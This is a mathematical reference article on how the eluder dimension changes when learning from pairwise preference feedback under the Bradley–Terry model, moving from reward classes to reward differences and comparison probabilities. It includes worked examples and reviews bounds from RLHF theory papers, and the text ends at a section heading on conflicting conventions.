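# Eluder dimension under preference feedback: from reward classes to Bradley–Terry comparison probabilities

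## Eluder dimension and learning from comparisons

The eluder dimension measures how hard a class of functions is to learn for someone who chooses which points to observe. It is the length of the longest sequence of points such that, for each point, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier points but differ clearly at that one. Russo and Van Roy introduced the notion in 2013, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, and explained the name with a politician who tries to elude a group of reporters. Each thing she tells them must not follow from what she has already said. The dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

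Russo and Van Roy considered a learner who sees a number after each choice. Often no such number exists, and a person instead says which of two things is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns from their choices. Human judgments are expensive, so it matters how many comparisons a learner needs. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) points out that InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, learned from only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, a tiny amount next to the text used to train its base model. The eluder dimension is a standard tool for bounding the number of comparisons needed. But each comparison gives only a noisy reading of a probability that depends on the difference between two rewards, so the learner never sees a reward itself.

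### One bit per comparison

In the simplest setting, the learner picks two options from a set each round and shows them to a person. It receives a 1 if the person prefers the first and a 0 if they prefer the second, with no score or margin. *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, a 2026 paper on this kind of problem, adds a context to each round. In a language model, the context would be the user's prompt and the options would be two responses to it.

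In sequential problems, the person compares trajectories, which are records of the states a system passed through and the actions it took over $H$ steps. The learner picks two policies (rules for choosing an action in each state), runs each once and gets one bit of feedback on the resulting pair. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the learner a bit every round, while Wu and Sun let it decide whether to ask about each pair. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) lets the learner submit only trajectories it actually produced, since people may have no useful opinion about synthetic ones. Below, "option" covers trajectories too.

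A model of the person has to connect the bit to something worth learning. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every option $x$ has a reward $r(x)$ and the person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here the link function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, and reward differences of 1, 2 and 5 give about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.993. The curve flattens as the difference grows, so going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 adds about one. Other increasing links are possible. Wu and Sun note that the straight line $(z+1)/2$ works if differences stay between −1 and 1.

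*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions of the model, that only reward differences matter and that preferences are transitive, and adds that real preferences violate both. It also describes the reward as "scale-free", which isn't quite right for a fixed logistic link. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the preference probabilities, but doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. The size of the rewards therefore determines how decisive the person is in this model.

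### Rewards, differences and probabilities

The learner does not know the true reward function. It starts from a set of candidates and assumes that the truth is among them, an assumption that theorists call realizability. That set generates two more:

- The *reward class* $\mathcal{R}$ contains the candidate reward functions $r$, each a function of one option.
- The *difference class* $\mathcal{D}$ contains the functions $(x,y) \mapsto r(x) - r(y)$ for $r \in \mathcal{R}$, each a function of a pair of options.
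- The *preference class* $\mathcal{P}$ contains the functions $(x,y) \mapsto \sigma(r(x) - r(y))$, also on pairs.

Take three items $a$, $b$, $c$ and three candidates. The last two columns list the pairs in the order $(a,b)$, $(b,c)$, $(a,c)$.

| Candidate | Rewards of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Differences | Preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 |
| $r_2$ | 1, 2, 0 | −1, 2, 1 | 0.27, 0.88, 0.73 |
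| $r_3$ | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 |

The candidates $r_1$ and $r_3$ differ by a constant, so their rows agree from the third column on, and no number of comparisons can separate them. This does no harm when choosing an item, because both rank $a$ first. The learner does need to separate $r_1$ from $r_2$, which disagree about the best item. This would take many more comparisons on $(b,c)$, where the two candidates predict 73% and 88%, than on $(a,b)$, where they predict 73% and 27%. The largest absolute difference in the table, 2, is the reward range $B$ of this example.

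A preference class can be defined without rewards. Chen and colleagues start from functions $f$ with values in $[0,1]$ that satisfy $f(x,y) + f(y,x) = 1$. Every Bradley–Terry model has this property, since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. Cyclic preferences, such as those in rock-paper-scissors, also have it, though no reward function can produce them.

### The definition

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be any class of real-valued functions on a set of points, and let $\varepsilon > 0$ be a scale. A point $x$ is *ε-independent* of points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if $\mathcal{F}$ contains two functions $f$ and $g$ with

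$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and yet} \quad f(x) - g(x) > \varepsilon.$$

The *eluder dimension* $\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every point is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the points before it. The same $\varepsilon'$ applies to the whole sequence, but the pair $f, g$ may change from point to point. Russo and Van Roy present this as a relaxation of the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which each is linearly independent of those before it.

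For $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{P}$, a "point" is a pair of options, and for $\mathcal{P}$ the scale $\varepsilon$ is measured in probability instead of reward. The table shows both effects at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. In $\mathcal{R}$, the sequence can start with item $c$, where $r_1$ and $r_3$ differ by 1. Item $a$ can come next because $r_1$ and $r_2$ agree on $c$ and differ by 1 on $a$. No two candidates agree on both items, so the sequence stops there. No other order gives a longer one, so the dimension of $\mathcal{R}$ is 2. In $\mathcal{D}$ only two distinct functions remain, and once a pair of items separates them, no later pair can extend the sequence, so the dimension is 1. The dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ is also 1, because its two functions differ by 0.46 on $(a,b)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ drops to 0, while that of $\mathcal{D}$ stays at 1.

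The strict inequality in the second condition affects hand counts. With it, no point is ε-independent of a set that contains it, so a sequence never repeats a point and the dimension cannot exceed the number of points. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use $\ge$. Suppose there is a single point and two functions, with values 0 and 1 there. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the strict version gives dimension 1, while the weak version gives 2 because the point can appear twice in the sequence at $\varepsilon' = 1$. The counts below use the strict version.

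### A linear class in two dimensions

Suppose each option is a vector $x$ in the plane of length at most 1, and each candidate reward is $r_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x$ with $\theta$ of length at most 1. Two candidates differ at $x$ by $\rho \cdot x$, where $\rho$, the difference of their parameter vectors, has length at most 2. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

If the sequence opens with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it ends there at scale 0.1, so its length is 2, the same as in linear algebra. It ends because two candidates that nearly agree on both points have $|\rho| \le 0.1$, so they differ by at most 0.1 everywhere.

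An eluder can do better by starting with short vectors, which reveal little. Consider points $(c_1, 0), (c_2, 0), \dots$ along one axis. Agreement on the earlier points means $|\rho_1|\sqrt{\sum_{i<k} c_i^2} \le 0.1$, and disagreement at the next point requires $c_k|\rho_1| > 0.1$. Both can hold only if $c_k^2$ exceeds the sum of all the earlier squares. Since $|\rho_1| \le 2$, $c_k^2$ must also exceed 0.0025. The squared lengths can therefore be slightly above 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.64, which gives ten points before the next doubling would pass 1. The other axis gives ten more, so the dimension is at least 20. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds two points per axis, so this lower bound grows logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$.

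For the upper bound, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, use a determinant. Let $V$ be a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the points so far. Every surprising point multiplies $\det V$ by at least 3/2. But vectors of bounded length can make $\det V$ grow only polynomially in their number, at most like the $d$-th power. Exponential growth stays below polynomial growth only for a while, and solving for the crossing point gives, for options of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most $S$,

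$$\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon) \;\le\; 1 + \frac{3e}{e-1}\; d\, \ln\!\Big(3 + \frac{12\,S^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

A $d$-dimensional linear class has eluder dimension of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $d=2$, $S=1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 68, so the true value lies between 20 and 68. The formula doesn't depend on the number of options, which may be infinite.

### One special point among N

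Take $N$ points and $N$ functions, where $f_i$ equals 1 at point $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Let $0 < \varepsilon < 1$ and go through the points in order. At point $k < N$, the functions $f_k$ and $f_N$ differ by 1, and both are 0 at all earlier points. Points $1, \dots, N-1$ therefore form a valid sequence. Point $N$ cannot be added, because any two distinct functions in the class already differ by 1 somewhere among the first $N-1$ points. The same argument works for any order of the points, so the dimension is exactly $N-1$.

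Russo and Van Roy give $N$ for this class, which would be correct if the class also contained the zero function, since that function can pair with $f_N$ at the last point. The count of $N-1$ agrees with a general bound that Li, Foster and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021). They use a slightly smaller variant of the dimension, in which one of the two functions stays fixed for the whole sequence, and show that it is at most the number of functions minus one.

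The example also explains why the theory needed a new dimension. Predicting the value at a random point is easy, because always answering 0 is wrong with probability only $1/N$. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure for learning from random examples, is 1 for this class. Finding the special point is harder, because each failed try rules out only one candidate. The search takes about $N/2$ tries on average, and on a continuum of points it never ends.

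Most classes of interest lie between these two extremes. A class can have a small eluder dimension without having a low-dimensional linear structure. Li and colleagues construct classes with eluder dimension $d$ for which any representation as a linear function followed by a monotone link needs a number of dimensions exponential in $d$.

### Why the dimension appears in guarantees

Consider a learner that sees noisy values and wants the point with the highest one. An optimistic learner keeps a *confidence set*, the candidates whose summed squared distance from the least-squares fit, over the points tried so far, is at most some threshold $\beta_t$. It then picks the point to which some surviving candidate assigns the highest value. Suppose the truth has survived. The best point's true value cannot exceed the highest surviving estimate at that point, which in turn cannot exceed the highest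 surviving estimate at the point the learner picked. So the learner's loss in that round is at most the *width* of the confidence set at its chosen point, meaning the largest disagreement there between two survivors. It errs only where survivors disagree, and there the observation teaches it something. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen: for thresholds that never decrease, Russo and Van Roy prove that over $T$ rounds

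$$\#\{t : \text{width at the chosen point} > \varepsilon\} \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta_T}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right)\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon).$$

The proof is a pigeonhole argument. If two survivors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at the new point, they also differ by more than $\varepsilon$, in root summed squares, on every earlier group of points on which the new point $\varepsilon$-depends. Survivors are close to the same fit, so their total squared difference on the past is at most $4\beta_T$, and the new point can depend on fewer than $4\beta_T/\varepsilon^2$ disjoint groups. The proof then sorts the rounds with large width into disjoint groups, adding each new point to a group of which it is still independent, so no group can grow longer than the eluder dimension. Too many wide rounds would fill all the groups and leave a point that depends on all of them, which contradicts the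 limit on their number. This bounds the number of wide rounds, and adding up the widths then bounds the regret, the learner's total shortfall.

Researchers still use this argument regularly. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) starts from the same definition and describes the dimension as controlling how long uncertainty can last along a sequence of actions.

### From rewards to observed probabilities

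With comparisons, the noisy observation is the person's bit, and its mean is the preference probability. A least-squares fit to the bits is therefore a fit within $\mathcal{P}$, and the inequality above uses the dimension of $\mathcal{P}$. But people can usually describe $\mathcal{R}$, for instance by assuming that rewards are linear in known features. Papers on preference learning apply the dimension to different classes, so two results that mention "the eluder dimension" may be about different quantities. Chen and colleagues assume a bound for the preference class, *OPRIDE* (2026) assumes one for the difference class, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines the dimension once for general preferences and again, through the reward class, for Bradley–Terry.

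Getting from $\mathcal{R}$ to $\mathcal{P}$ takes two steps, and each could change the dimension. Subtraction removes the constant, which does not affect comparisons, and this lowered the dimension from 2 to 1 in the table. But subtraction also replaces single options with pairs, which gives an eluder many more points to choose from. Leaving the constant in may also increase the dimension. Wang and colleagues allow for it by adding an unknown shift to every candidate reward, and for a general class they show only that the dimension of the enlarged class is at most of order $H \dim_E(\mathcal{R}, \varepsilon/2)^{1.5}/\varepsilon$.

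The link then maps reward differences to comparison probabilities. A linear link shrinks every gap by the same factor, which only changes the scale. The logistic link shrinks gaps unevenly. Two candidates that put a difference at 0 and 1 give probabilities 0.23 apart, while two that put it at 4 and 5 give probabilities 0.011 apart. The definition of eluder dimension compares the gap at a new point with the gaps at old ones. If the old gaps lie where the curve is flat and the new one where it is steep, a point that is dependent on the old ones in $\mathcal{D}$ can be independent of them in $\mathcal{P}$. How many such points there can be depends on how flat the link gets within the reward range, as measured by $\kappa$, the reciprocal of its smallest slope there. It remains to determine how subtraction changes the dimension and how the link then changes it further.

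## From rewards to reward differences

Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of the rewards, and losing this information lowered the eluder dimension in the three-item table. Standard algorithms estimate the value of a policy, but comparisons determine that value only up to a shift, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason these algorithms don't carry over directly to preference feedback. Losing the level can also raise the dimension by a large amount, even before a link function is applied.

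Two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$ disagree by $h = f - g$. A learner who sees the reward of $x$ can tell them apart if $h(x)$ is large. For a learner who compares $x$ with $y$, the predicted reward differences disagree by $h(x) - h(y)$, so comparisons reveal only how $h$ varies between options. Subtraction removes any disagreement about a level common to all options. This lowers the eluder dimension when the common level makes the class hard to learn, and raises it when that level makes the class easy to learn.

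Comparisons between trajectories leave more than one constant in the reward undetermined. A comparison depends only on the two total rewards, so adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second doesn't affect the person's choices. Wu and Sun conclude that they cannot guarantee an accurate reward estimate for each state and action, and they measure the class of reward differences between trajectories instead of the reward class.

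### Linear rewards

If rewards are linear, taking differences adds little to the bounds on the eluder dimension. With $r_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x$, the difference in reward between two options is $\theta \cdot (x - y)$, which is linear in the same $d$ unknown parameters. Only the vector lengths change. If $x$ and $y$ have length at most 1, $x - y$ can have length up to 2, which has the same effect as doubling the bound $S$ on the parameters. In Russo and Van Roy's formula for linear classes, this adds at most about $6.6d$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. In the two-dimensional example with $S = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the upper bound rises from 68 to 81. The lower bound rises from 20 to 24, because the doubling sequence along each axis can include two more points.

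*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on games with very many players, restates Russo and Van Roy's bound for feature vectors of any bounded length but leaves the length out of the formula. The formula can't be right in general, because scaling every feature vector by some factor has the same effect as scaling every parameter vector by that factor. It is safe for features of length at most 1, so anyone applying it to feature differences has to rescale first.

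If a feature has the same value for every option, as an intercept does, subtraction cancels it and the linear dimension falls from $d$ to $d - 1$. Quadratic rewards behave like linear ones, since $\phi(x)^\top \Theta\, \phi(x)$ is linear in the entries of the matrix $\Theta$. For $p$ features, the eluder dimension given in the same paper is of order $p^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$, and subtraction again changes only the constants and the logarithm.

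A similar argument covers any finite set of options. The eluder dimension is at most the number of points in the domain, a bound that *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) also uses. For the rewards of $N + 1$ items this bound is $N + 1$, but for $\mathcal{D}$ it is the number of pairs, $N(N+1)/2$. We can get a better bound for $\mathcal{D}$ because every difference among the items is a linear function of the $N$ numbers $r(i) - r(0)$. The dimension of $\mathcal{D}$ is therefore at most of order $N \log(NB/\varepsilon)$, where $B$ is the reward range.

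### A class that subtraction makes hard

That ceiling still permits a large jump, from a small constant for $\mathcal{R}$ to about $N$ for $\mathcal{D}$. The following example, constructed for this reference, has such a jump. There are items $0, 1, \dots, N$ with $N \ge 3$, and candidates $r_1, \dots, r_N$ given by

$$r_j(0) = 0, \qquad r_j(i) = 3j + \mathbb{1}[i = j] \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

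where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For $N = 4$ the rewards are:

| Candidate | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| $r_3$ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| $r_4$ | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |

Under $r_j$, the best item is item $j$, by a margin of 1 over the other items from 1 to $N$. A learner who sees rewards can find it from a single reward, because the reward's level identifies $j$. For example, if any item has reward 6 or 7, the true candidate is $r_2$ and the best item is item 2.

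The dimension of $\mathcal{R}$ is accordingly small. Take two candidates whose indices are $m$ apart. On every item from 1 to $N$ they differ by at least $3m - 1$ and at most $3m + 1$. (Item 0 never appears in a sequence, because all candidates agree on it.) If $n$ points come before a new one, the two conditions for $\varepsilon'$-independence require

$$\sqrt{n}\,(3m-1) \le \varepsilon' < 3m + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sqrt{n} < \frac{3m+1}{3m-1} \le 2 .$$

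So $n \le 3$, and a sequence has at most 4 points at every resolution. A slightly more careful count lowers this bound to 3, and items 1, 2, 3 attain it at $\varepsilon' = 3.7$.

Now let the learner see differences. Comparing item $i$ with item 1 gives

$$r_j(i) - r_j(1) = \mathbb{1}[i=j] - \mathbb{1}[j=1],$$

and the level $3j$ is gone. Go through the pairs $(2,1), (3,1), \dots, (N-1,1)$ in order. At the pair $(k,1)$, the candidates $r_k$ and $r_N$ differ by 1, while on all earlier pairs both predict a difference of 0. So the sequence is valid at resolution $1/2$, or at any resolution below 1, and the dimension of $\mathcal{D}$ is at least $N - 2$. For $N = 1{,}000$, subtraction takes the dimension from 3 to at least 998.

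This is the previous section's search for one special point among $N$. The learner has to try items one by one, because two ordinary items tie exactly. In the reward class, the learner could avoid this search because the reward level encoded which item was special. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general bound on the dimension of $\mathcal{D}$ that depends only on the dimension of $\mathcal{R}$.

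### Adding a free constant

Wang and colleagues handle the lost constant by putting it into the class. For rewards between 0 and $H$, they define

$$\overline{\mathcal{R}} = \{\, r + c : r \in \mathcal{R},\; c \in [-H, 0] \,\}.$$

They chose this because their learner compares every trajectory with a fixed anchor trajectory $x_0$. It then learns the function $r(x) - r(x_0)$, which has a single argument and belongs to $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ with $c = -r(x_0)$. A bound for $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ therefore covers comparisons with any anchor, whatever its reward.

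Their Lemma B.1 treats linear rewards with parameters of length at most $\gamma$. Since $\theta \cdot x + c$ is the inner product of $(\theta, c)$ with $(x, 1)$, the enlarged class is linear in $d + 1$ dimensions, and

$$\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal{R}}, \varepsilon) \le C(d+1)\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\gamma + H}{\varepsilon}\right) + 1$$

for an absolute constant $C$. The free constant costs one extra dimension, and $H$ enters only through a logarithm.

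For a general class the price is much higher. Lemma B.2 gives, for $\varepsilon < 1$,

$$\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal{R}}, \varepsilon) \le \frac{216\,H}{\varepsilon}\,\dim_E(\mathcal{R}, \varepsilon/2)^{1.5} .$$

The proof starts from a sequence of $m$ points $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with target values $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Each point $x_i$ comes with a candidate $r_i$ and a constant $c_i$. The square root of the summed squared errors of $r_i + c_i$ on all earlier points is at most $\varepsilon$, but $r_i + c_i$ misses $y_i$ by at least $\varepsilon$. The idea is to find many points with almost the same constant, because the constant no longer matters for those points.

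So cut the interval $[-H, 0]$ into about $H/\varepsilon_0$ short pieces of width $\varepsilon_0$. By the pigeonhole principle, some piece contains the constants of at least $k \approx m\varepsilon_0/H$ points. Keep only those points, replace all their constants by one common value $\bar{c}$, and move $\bar{c}$ over to the targets. This changes each error by at most $\varepsilon_0$, which adds up to at most $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_0$ over the earlier points. Wang and colleagues choose the width so that $\varepsilon_0 \le \varepsilon/(4\sqrt{k})$. What remains is a sequence for $\mathcal{R}$ itself, in which the summed squared error on earlier points is at most $2\varepsilon^2$ and the new error is at least $\varepsilon/2$. A known counting result, of the same kind as the one that limits the number of wide rounds, then gives

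$$k \le \left(1 + \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{(\varepsilon/2)^2}\right)\dim_E(\mathcal{R}, \varepsilon/2) = 9\,\dim_E(\mathcal{R}, \varepsilon/2).$$

The exponent 1.5 comes from the choice of width. A longer sequence needs narrower pieces, with $\varepsilon_0$ shrinking like $m^{-1/3}$, so the number of pieces grows with $m$. Solving for $m$ raises the exponent on the dimension from 1 to 1.5.

### What the proof bounds

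In this proof, $r_i + c_i$ changes from point to point, but the function it disagrees with keeps the same values, the targets $y_1, y_2, \dots$. Wang and colleagues state the lemma for the two-sided dimension, whose definition lets both functions change. Their argument bounds only the dimension relative to one fixed function, which can be thought of as the truth. The two-sided dimension is at least as large, and the proof doesn't cover it.

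This makes little difference for regret bounds. An optimistic learner's loss in a round is at most the gap between the highest surviving estimate at the chosen point and the true reward there, so one member of the pair is always the true reward function. The same reasoning applies to the learner of Wang and colleagues, which doesn't rely on optimism. It queries the person about a trajectory only if two surviving reward functions differ on it by at least $2\varepsilon_0$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the target accuracy, not the width in the proof. At least one of the two must then differ from the true reward by at least $\varepsilon_0$.

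Several papers define the dimension directly in its fixed-truth version. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) defines the dimension of a preference class relative to a fixed preference $P^*$, using a sequence of points, each paired with one alternative preference. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) also measures disagreement with the true function, but for reward differences.

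The $r_j$ example shows that no better proof can remove the factor $H/\varepsilon$. With the constant $-3j$ added to candidate $r_j$, the function $r_j - 3j$ is 1 at item $j$ and 0 at the other items from 1 to $N$. These functions form the class with one special point, which has dimension $N - 1$ at every resolution below 1, so $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ has dimension at least $N - 1$. This also holds for the fixed-truth version, since $r_N - 3N$ can serve as the fixed function for the whole sequence. The largest reward is $H = 3N + 1$, so the lower bound equals $(H-4)/3$, while the dimension of $\mathcal{R}$ stays at 3.

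Multiplying all rewards by the same factor turns this into a statement about $H/\varepsilon$. If the margin of the best item is just above $\varepsilon$ instead of 1, the dimension of $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ is still at least $N - 1$, which is now about $H/(3\varepsilon)$. Linear growth in $H/\varepsilon$ is therefore unavoidable for general classes. With its constant of 216, the lemma's upper bound is loose in this example. For $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the bound is about 676,000, but the dimension can't exceed 101 because the class is defined on 101 items. The example leaves open whether the exponent 1.5 is necessary.

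### Anchored and free comparisons

In the $r_j$ example, what the learner learns depends on which pairs it compares. If it always uses item 0 as the anchor, it learns $r_j(i) - r_j(0) = r_j(i)$, so the anchored class is the reward class itself, which has dimension 3. If it uses item 1 as the anchor instead, the level cancels in the differences.

| Comparisons | Largest reward difference | Dimension at resolution 1/2 |
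|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to $N$ with item 0 | $3N + 1$ | 3 |
| Items 2 to $N$ with item 1 | 1 | at least $N - 2$ |

An anchor therefore keeps the dimension small only if it preserves the informative level, and item 0 does so only because its reward is known and far from all the others. That distance makes the candidates harder to distinguish when the learner sees choices instead of differences. Under the logistic link, a person prefers item 1 to item 0 with probability 0.9975 if $j = 2$ and 0.9999 if $j = 3$, so a few answers are unlikely to show which candidate is correct. In this class, the learner can have a small dimension or a small reward range, but no single anchor gives both.

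Comparisons with a bad option may also add large regret themselves. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe two ways to score a round. Weak regret counts only the better of the two options, while average regret compares the best option with the mean of the two. Under average regret, every comparison with item 0 adds at least $(3j+1)/2$, while a comparison between two items from 1 to $N$ adds at most 1. Average regret is probably the more natural score for a recommendation system that shows both items to a user.

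Many algorithms don't use an anchor. Wu and Sun compare each new policy with the one from the previous round, so both sides of the comparison keep changing. The algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues chooses the two options jointly, scoring each pair by the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero if the two options are the same. When both options can vary, the relevant class is $\mathcal{D}$, with points $(x, y)$. It contains every anchored class as a special case, so its dimension is at least that of the worst anchor. Lemma B.2 doesn't bound this dimension, because functions in $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ have only one argument and a single constant can't absorb the reward of a comparator that changes from round to round.

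The dimension of $\mathcal{D}$ is a worst case over all sequences of pairs, and an algorithm may never produce the worst sequences. In the example, this dimension is at least $N - 2$ even for a learner that only compares items with item 0. A guarantee based on $\mathcal{D}$ can therefore be far too pessimistic for such an anchored learner, and a guarantee based on an anchored class does not apply to a learner that can compare any pair.

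### One constant per prompt

In language-model training, both responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt. The person's choices then never connect the reward levels of two prompts, and the unknown constant may be different for each. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, the dimension for the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt $x$:

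$$\big(r(x,a) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,a') + c(x)\big) = r(x,a) - r(x,a').$$

Any function $c(x)$ of the prompt cancels in the reward difference. This can greatly lower the dimension, as a second example made for this reference shows. Suppose there are $M$ prompts and the candidate rewards are $b(x) + q(x,a)$, where $q$ is known and $b$ may be any assignment of 0 or 1 to the prompts. The function $b$ marks which prompts tend to get high scores whatever the answer. The dimension of $\mathcal{R}$ at any resolution below 1 is $M$, because the values of $b$ on earlier prompts don't determine its value on a new one. The difference class contains a single function, so its dimension is 0. Comparisons therefore can't be used to learn $b$, but $b$ has no effect on which response is best.

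But the free-constant construction no longer works. The class $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ has one constant for all options, which is right when the person may compare any option with the same anchor. If each prompt has its own free constant, and these constants can vary by more than $\varepsilon$, the class has dimension at least $M$ on single responses, even if $\mathcal{R}$ contains only one function. The pigeonhole proof also fails, because it would have to sort lists of $M$ constants into boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially in $M$.

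A learner can avoid this by fixing an anchor response $a_0(x)$ for each prompt and learning $r(x,a) - r(x,a_0(x))$, which contains no unknown constant. Whether the resulting class has a small dimension depends on the anchors, as before. The online algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* comes close to this. It always draws the second response from a reference policy, typically the model before preference training, though that response is random rather than fixed. However, the dimension in the paper's guarantee still takes the worst case over all pairs of responses, so the guarantee doesn't benefit from the restriction.

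### Which class each paper measures

Papers make assumptions about the eluder dimension of different function classes, from rewards to comparison probabilities. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) applies the definition to functions of a single state and action, without taking reward differences. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states its general theorem in terms of the complexity of the comparison class. Wang and colleagues appear twice in the table because they use a different class for preferences that no reward function can explain.

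| Work | Class measured | A point in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* | rewards, $\mathcal{R}$ | one state and action |
| Wang and colleagues, reward-based preferences | rewards plus a constant, $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ | one trajectory, or one state and action |
| Wu and Sun | differences, $\mathcal{D}$ | two trajectories |
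| *OPRIDE* | differences, $\mathcal{D}$ | two trajectories |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | differences, $\mathcal{D}$, relative to the truth | two options |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | differences for Bradley–Terry, probabilities for general preferences | a prompt and two responses |
| *When Greedy Sampling Explores* | the same two, and $\mathcal{R}$ for numeric rewards | a prompt and two responses (one for $\mathcal{R}$) |
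| Chen and colleagues | probabilities, $\mathcal{P}$ | two trajectories |
| Wang and colleagues, general preferences | probabilities, $\mathcal{P}$ | two trajectories |
| *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* | probabilities, $\mathcal{P}$, relative to the truth | a context and two actions |
| *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* | comparison class | a comparison |

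The entries also differ in how they define the dimension. Wu and Sun's regret bound uses a variant that sums absolute differences instead of squares and is never larger than the usual dimension. The two papers on greedy sampling replace the longest sequence with a sum over $T$ rounds. Each term is the square of the largest possible disagreement at that round's point relative to past disagreement, capped at 1.

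A bound on the eluder dimension of $\mathcal{R}$ is the easiest to check, but it provides little guarantee for learning from comparisons. The $r_j$ class has dimension 3 and would satisfy such a bound, yet a learner that compares items 1 to $N$ with each other would still have to search over about $N$ items. A bound on the dimension of $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ fixes this problem for anchored comparisons. However, deriving that bound from one on $\mathcal{R}$ through Lemma B.2 introduces a factor of $H/\varepsilon$, and $H$ is large for long trajectories.

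Assuming a bound on $\mathcal{D}$ avoids the problem of subtraction. This is legitimate, and for linear rewards it adds almost no restriction, but for a richer class the bound still has to be proved. *OPRIDE* shows how easily the two classes get confused. It states its formal assumption and theorem for return differences, but its informal discussion of query selection describes the number of samples needed to estimate the reward function as proportional to the eluder dimension of the reward class. In the $r_j$ example, the eluder dimensions of the two classes are 3 and at least $N - 2$.

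An assumption about the eluder dimension of $\mathcal{P}$ covers both the subtraction of rewards and the link function. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the assumed dimension therefore includes any effect of the link, and the theorem doesn't show that effect separately.

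## The slope constant kappa and its growth with the reward range

To study the effect of the link function separately from that of subtraction, we need a measure of how flat the link gets. For a reward range $B$, define

$$\alpha = \min_{|z|\le B}\sigma'(z), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\max_{|z|\le B}\sigma'(z)}{\min_{|z|\le B}\sigma'(z)}.$$

If two candidates predict reward differences that are $\Delta$ apart, their preference probabilities are at least $\alpha\Delta$ apart. So if their probabilities are $\delta$ apart, their reward differences are at most $\kappa\delta$ apart. The slope ratio $\rho$ is the link's steepest slope divided by its flattest. (In the earlier linear example, $\rho$ stood for a difference of parameter vectors.) The logistic link is steepest at $z=0$, where its slope is 1/4, so $\rho = \kappa/4$.

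A large $\kappa$ means that the link is nearly flat somewhere, while a large $\rho$ means that it shrinks some gaps much more than others. Several papers describe $\kappa$ as the link's degree of non-linearity, which works for the logistic link but not in general, because a straight line with slope 1/100 has $\kappa = 100$ and $\rho = 1$.

### Conflicting conventions

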